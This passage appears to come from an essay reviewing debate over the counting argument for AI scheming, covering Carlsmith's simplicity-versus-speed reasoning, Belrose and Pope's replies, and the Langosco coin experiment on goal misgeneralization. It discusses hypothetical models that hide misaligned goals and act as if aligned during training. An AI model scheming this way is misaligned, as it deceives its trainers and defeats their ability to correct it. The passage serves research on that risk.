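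He therefore concedes that a preference for speed would count against schemers, but expects training to favour simplicity more than speed. His evidence is that the smallest language models able to fit their training data tend to generalize worst. Boolean sampling cannot settle which preference is stronger, because every network drawn from a given fully connected architecture does the same amount of arithmetic. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement.

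Carlsmith also finds one implication of the simplicity argument implausible. If training selected strongly for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, or whatever else was easiest to specify. One can avoid this implication by assuming that concepts important in training are easier to turn into goals. But the trainers' objective is among the most important of those concepts, so the same assumption makes the intended goal easier to specify too.

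One example, from the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, is a video-game experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this, although countless stranger rules also fitted the new data. Defenders of the counting argument reply that this agent was far too limited to scheme, and that a model that could scheme would get the coin in those levels whatever its goal was, so the levels would not distinguish it from a model that wanted the coin.
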